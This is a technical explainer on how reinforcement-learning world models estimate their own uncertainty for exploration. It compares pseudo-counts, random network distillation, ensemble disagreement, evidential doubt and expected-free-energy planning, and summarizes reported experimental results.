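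Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026) quantify this problem in *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*. DreamerV3 mixes 1% of a uniform distribution into every prediction so that no outcome has zero probability. In a table of counts that starts each row with two imaginary observations, those two make up 1% of the row after 198 real ones. The network therefore predicts as if it had tried every transition 198 times, including those it has never tried. Starting with more or fewer imaginary observations would change the 198, but it would still be the same for every transition.

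### Three substitutes for a count

Bellemare and colleagues compute a "pseudo-count" from a density model, a program that gives each picture a probability based on the pictures so far. They compare the picture's probability just before the model learns from it, ρ, with its probability just after, ρ′. In a table with n observations, N of them of this picture, ρ would be N/n and ρ′ would be (N+1)/(n+1). Solving for N gives

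$$\hat N=\frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}$$

If seeing a picture once raises the probability a model assigns to it from 0.02 to 0.0297, the picture's pseudo-count is 2. If the probability rises only to 0.0201, the pseudo-count is 196, because the model had little left to learn about such pictures. A picture that the agent has never seen can have a high pseudo-count if it resembles many it has seen.

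*Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) lists two of the conditions a density model must meet for the formula to work. Seeing a picture must not lower its probability, since the pseudo-count would then be negative, and the model must learn more slowly over time. If a model always moved 0.1% of the way towards the latest picture, the pseudo-count of a picture that made up 2% of the model's experience would stay at about 20, even after a million sightings.

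Random network distillation uses prediction error instead. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) leave one network with random weights untrained and train a second to copy its output on the pictures the agent has seen. The second network copies well on similar pictures and badly on others, so its error can serve as a novelty bonus. Burda and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, training on zeros and a varying number of examples of another digit. The more examples of that digit the second network had seen, the smaller its error on new ones.

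The third substitute is disagreement within an ensemble, a group of networks that learn the same task from the same data but start from different random weights. *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020) used it in an agent called Plan2Explore. Each network predicts what follows the current state and action. The predictions converge where data are plentiful and usually differ where data are lacking. Their spread approximates the expected information gain, which earlier sections computed from counts.

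Disagreement works better than the other two measures for the door in B because ensemble members take the action as an input. They can disagree about opening the door before the agent tries it, and Plan2Explore can plan a route to it. The pseudo-count and the copying error, in the versions described here, depend only on the picture. The agent has been in B eight times, so B is familiar by both measures whether the agent is about to walk on or open the door. With either measure, the agent would receive a bonus for the larder only once it got there.

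### Early results on games and robots

*Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game, was the standard test of exploration in the late 2010s. The player has to get through rooms full of traps, and rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. Most earlier agents scored close to zero. The agent with pseudo-counts learned to get through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level within 50 million frames of play. The agent of Burda and colleagues often found 22 and occasionally finished the level, but it played for about two billion frames. Agents rewarded only for the copying error, and not for the game's score, consistently found more than half of the rooms.

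Plan2Explore explored 20 simulated control tasks from camera images, without rewards. It then solved them better than earlier agents of its kind, both without further practice and with a little more practice.

These results show that the bonuses lead agents to new places. They are weaker evidence that the bonuses measure ignorance, since an agent can explore well with a crude signal that is higher in new rooms than in old ones. A stricter test is whether the signal is calibrated, meaning that its size matches the size of the model's errors. An agent deciding whether to risk entering a cellar needs calibration because it has to weigh its uncertainty against a reward.

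### Mistaking noise for novelty

A television showing static is a curiosity trap, of the kind described earlier, for an agent that earns a bonus for failing to predict the next image. Burda and colleagues call this the "noisy TV" problem and list four causes of prediction error: too little data, randomness, a network that lacks the necessary information or is too simple, and training that fails to find the best weights. Only the first is a reason to explore. Random network distillation removes the second and third causes by training a network to predict the output of a fixed function that it could reproduce exactly, though training can still fail to find the best weights.

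The method can also fail if the second network learns too well. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) notes that the bonus disappears over time as the second network learns to copy the first in general, and that the method depends on a good choice of the initial random network. If the copy is accurate everywhere, the agent gets no bonus for a room it has never entered.

With enough data on TV static, every member of an ensemble predicts the same average picture, a uniform grey, so their disagreement fades even though each member still gets every frame wrong.

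*From Curiosity to Competence* (Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu, 2025) compared three motives for exploring without reward in small grid worlds with walls, slippery ice and deadly lava: information gain, novelty and empowerment. Novelty, which here depends only on visits to a state, favours states the agent has rarely visited. Empowerment favours states where the agent's choice of action has the most influence over what happens next.

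The first agents given the motives used a table of counts. The information-gain agent discovered the most states, but it often slipped off the ice into the lava while trying to learn how the ice worked. The empowerment agent stayed where it started and never died. An agent that added the two scores explored most of the world and found more states per death.

They then gave the same motives to a version of DreamerV3, which had to learn from pictures its own compact code, called a latent state, to summarize what the agent had seen. The novelty agent explored the least, because a few details of the code kept changing and each change registered as a new state. The information-gain agent got stuck near its starting point in a world where walls moved at random.

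Its score measured how much each new picture changed the network's estimate of the latent state. A randomly moving wall keeps changing that estimate however long the agent watches, so the score measured surprise rather than true information gain, which shrinks with practice. The experiment measured discoveries, deaths and rewards and didn't test calibration directly, but it shows how a measure that is sound for tabular models can work poorly for neural networks.

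### Agreement without evidence

Ensemble members share their training data, their design and usually their method of training, so they may all fill a gap in the data the same way. In the 100-metre corridor with a puddle at 40 metres, the agent had tested the floor only at 30 and 50. Five networks would probably all fit a smooth curve between the two tests and predict ordinary floor at 40 metres.

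Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) show this effect on a small artificial problem in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*. They fitted an ensemble of ten networks to a few clusters of points on a curve. The ensemble's uncertainty fell sharply between the clusters, even though it had no data there.

Their remedy gives each member a fixed random function and trains the rest of the network to cancel it out wherever there are data. Away from the data, nothing cancels the random functions, so the members still disagree. The designer chooses how wavy these functions are, which determines how far from the data the disagreement returns. The members would still disagree about the puddle if the functions were very wavy, but not if they were nearly straight. This choice is again a prior about how much the agent can infer from one observation about neighbouring ones. Diaz-Bone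 and colleagues expect their simple version to be less suitable when inputs have many dimensions.

The idea has also been applied to networks that estimate values without a world model. In three reward-free exploration tasks, the resulting agent covered more ground than all its rivals in two and matched the best one in the third. Random network distillation improved on an ordinary agent in two of the tasks but failed in a spiral maze. A separate test on a simulated pole and cart compared uncertainty with the actual error in the estimated values, and the training method made the two agree better. That test is evidence about calibration, while the coverage results show only better exploration.

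### Imagined trips that return to familiar ground

DreamerV3 learns from imagined trajectories, in which its world model predicts each latent state from its previous prediction, so small errors can build up. People who use ensembles generally assume that disagreement among the models will also build up, and will show when a trajectory has become unreliable.

In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on the type of latent model that Dreamer agents use. They trained agents five times on each of four simulated tasks, such as making a two-legged walker run. For each training run, they took the ten starting states on which an ensemble of five networks disagreed most and the ten on which it disagreed least. From each state they used the model to predict ten trajectories of 50 steps, then played the same actions in the simulator and compared the predicted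 body positions with the simulated ones.

The error grew along the imagined trajectories from both familiar and unfamiliar starts, but the ensemble's disagreement did not grow with it. From unfamiliar starts, disagreement began high and quickly fell to the level seen from familiar starts. Some of that fall may be regression to the mean, because the unfamiliar starts were the states with the highest disagreement. The familiar starts are clearer evidence, because disagreement stayed low throughout while the error grew.

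Berger and colleagues suggest that the latent model pulls unfamiliar states towards familiar regions. Their plots of imagined trajectories are consistent with this, but they describe the plots as qualitative observations, not definitive findings. In one contrasting example, a model that directly predicted body positions became erratic and uncertain after an unfamiliar start.

Suppose the agent in the building imagines opening the door in B. The ensemble disagrees about what comes next. The model has no code for a larder, so it predicts something close to its code for room A. From then on the agent imagines an ordinary lap, with hardly any disagreement, though in reality it would be in the larder. A pessimistic planner that subtracts a penalty for disagreement at each step would penalize the first step but barely penalize the rest.

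The model also predicted systematically higher rewards for its imagined trips than the simulator gave for the same actions, over 1,000 random starts per training run. A trained agent spends much of its time on actions that earn high rewards, so the familiar regions tend to be the rewarding ones. Berger and colleagues suspect that better uncertainty estimates alone won't solve this and that the latent model itself may have to change.

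### Storing doubt with the prediction

Wen and colleagues argue that the problem starts with estimating uncertainty from the prediction. The agent with the lift gave the lift and the door in B the same probabilities, although it had taken the lift 1,000 times and never tried the door. A measure computed from the probabilities alone, such as their entropy (how spread out they are), can't distinguish the lift from the door.

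Their Lucid World Model uses the network's output as a set of counts, or "evidence", one for each possible result. If S is the total evidence and W the number of imaginary observations, the model's doubt is

$$u=\frac{W}{W+S}$$

In a table, S is the number of tries. With W = 2, doubt would be 17% for the walk from A, 50% for the door in A and 100% for the door in B.

How well a network fits the data depends only on the proportions, so fitting the data does not train it to get S right. Wen and colleagues therefore add a penalty for evidence during training. Sharp predictions need a lot of evidence, so evidence stays high where fitting the data requires sharp predictions and should fall elsewhere. Wen and colleagues prove that this works if each state-action pair has its own separate numbers. In a network, all pairs share the same weights, so training on walking from B could also raise the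 evidence for the door. Experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

Doubt also accumulates over an imagined trip. The model gives each step a degree of trust, which is high when doubt is low, and multiplies these together. If every step has a doubt of 10%, only about a quarter of the trust is left after 15 steps. This partly addresses the problem that Berger and colleagues found, because a trip that returns to familiar states does not regain the trust it has lost. But it still depends on the model's doubt rising at the step where the trip went wrong.

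One test used a maze. The researchers trained on one map, then opened a door to a sealed room and drove the same routes again. The score is the probability that a random frame from the new room gets a higher uncertainty than a random familiar frame, so 0.5 is chance. They applied their method to four existing world models:

| World model | Lucid doubt | Entropy | Random network distillation | Latent ensemble | Best of 11 rivals |
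|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| R2-Dreamer | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| EMERALD | 0.96 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| OC-STORM | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.75 |

Many of the rival measures score below 0.5, meaning they rated the new room as more familiar than the old ones. The room had the same kind of walls as the rest of the maze, and the models made sharp predictions about it. But with EMERALD and OC-STORM, some rivals did nearly as well as the new method, so the paper's general claim that earlier measures barely respond or point the wrong way is too strong.

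In a second test, the models predicted trajectories using random actions instead of the agent's own. Lucid doubt rose more than any rival measure in all 16 combinations of model and task. The rise ranged from 15% in a survival game to more than fivefold for a simulated walker.

In a more direct test of calibration, discarding the fifth of imagined steps with the least trust cut the average error of the remaining steps by 32%, compared with 19% when using the doubt of each step alone. Discarding the latest steps worked about as well as using trust. But among steps at the same depth, removing those with the least trust still cut the error by up to 23%.

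The size of the doubt is less reliable. Over one training run, the doubt about predictions one step ahead halved, while their error fell nearly 25-fold. The doubt fell as the predictions improved, but it was a poor guide to how much they had improved. An agent could use it to rank two doors, but should be wary of using it in a calculation like the one about the cellar in C.

The most striking result also has the least evidence behind it, a single pair of runs. An agent that turned back whenever its uncertainty stayed high for three frames reached its goal in 190 steps, while the same agent without this rule took 362. Both runs began in a dead end whose walls the researchers had repainted, so turning back was the right move. The same rule would have made the agent leave a repainted room that contained the goal.

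### Planning to learn

An exploring agent can instead treat uncertainty about a state as a reason to visit it. Nuijten and de Vries (2026) do this in *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models*, using the score from active inference, which combines the information an action is expected to yield with the agent's preferences. Their planner learns the whole transition model from scratch, whereas earlier planners of this kind relied on a model structure supplied by the designer.

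Their networks turn each state and action into a list of numbers φ, called features, and the last layer predicts the next state as a weighted sum of them. The agent keeps a probability distribution over these final weights only. The expected information from a transition is then

$$\frac d2\,\ln\bigl(1+\phi^{\top}S\,\phi\bigr),\qquad S=(\alpha I+\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1}$$

where d is the number of dimensions of the latent state, I the identity matrix, Φ the table of features from all recorded transitions, and α a constant that sets how uncertain the agent is at the start. If every state-action pair had a feature of its own, φᵀSφ would be 1/(α + N), with N the number of tries. With α = 1, the information per dimension would be 0.35 for an untried pair and 0.05 after eight tries. The formula therefore extends the visit count to cases where pairs share features. An unvisited state whose features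 resemble those of visited ones gets a low score, rightly or wrongly.

Agents had ten episodes to learn each of four classic control problems, with ten random seeds per problem. The reward appears only near the goal. The table shows the share of the tenth episode that agents spent in the goal region. PETS plans with an ensemble, here with a bonus for disagreement whose size the researchers tuned for each problem.

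| Problem | With information terms | Without them | PETS with tuned bonus | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 75% | 0% | 27% | 3% |
| Mountain car | 38% | 0% | 33% | 32% |
| Acrobot (two-link pendulum) | 21% | 0% | 13% | 3% |
| Cart-pole | 89% | 89% | 42% | 5% |

Without the information terms, the agent scored all plans that missed the goal equally, so it stayed near its start. By the tenth episode, it had visited 26% of the cells in a grid over the pendulum's possible states, compared with 58% for the full agent. On the acrobot, the figures were 0.2% and 17%. The information terms made no difference on the cart-pole, where even random actions often swing the pole upright. The mountain car result is hardly better than chance.

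These results show better exploration and better reward, but one measurement also compares the model's information gain in visited and unvisited cells. After the first episode on the pendulum, the median information gain was 0.105 nats in cells the agent had not visited and 0.038 nats in those it had. The score therefore reflected where the agent had not been, although the comparison doesn't show that it matches the size of the model's errors.

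A harder version of the cart-pole suggests that the information score S may not show what a model has failed to learn. With walls placed close to the cart, no method succeeded with any of six seeds, because the smooth model can't represent a collision. Collisions made up 18% of the steps and 62% of the error in the cart's predicted speed. Yet for given features, S depends only on which transitions the agent has recorded, not on how well the model predicted them. Each further crash therefore lowers the score near the wall, and the agent would lose its incentive to explore there even if the predictions stayed just as wrong.

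### Looking for the fridge

In *EpicWorldModel*, Feng, Ost and colleagues (2026) study a robot that has to find something it cannot see, such as a fridge in an unfamiliar kitchen. A model that predicts only one future may place the fridge wherever it usually was in the training data. EpicWorldModel draws ten possible futures for each plan and gives the plan a bonus for the variance among them. The robot then tends to turn towards parts of the kitchen where the fridge might be.

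In 60 simulated kitchen episodes per method, a model that made a single prediction reached the goal 45% of the time. Sampling several futures without the bonus raised this to 72%, and adding the bonus raised it to 80%. The bonus helped most when less than half of the goal was visible at the start, raising successes from one in six episodes to five. When the goal was in plain view, successes fell from 21 to 19 out of 22. These samples are small, but the pattern makes sense because searching wastes time when the goal is already visible.

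The variance across the ten predicted futures measures how much futures differ in kitchens like those in the 500 human demonstrations the model learned from. This helps the robot find a fridge, but it doesn't measure lack of data. A television showing static would have a high variance after any amount of training, so this bonus has the noisy TV problem that ensembles avoid. The variance can also be too low. In a kind of kitchen that the demonstrations never covered, all ten futures could put the fridge in the same wrong corner, and the robot would have no reason to look anywhere else.
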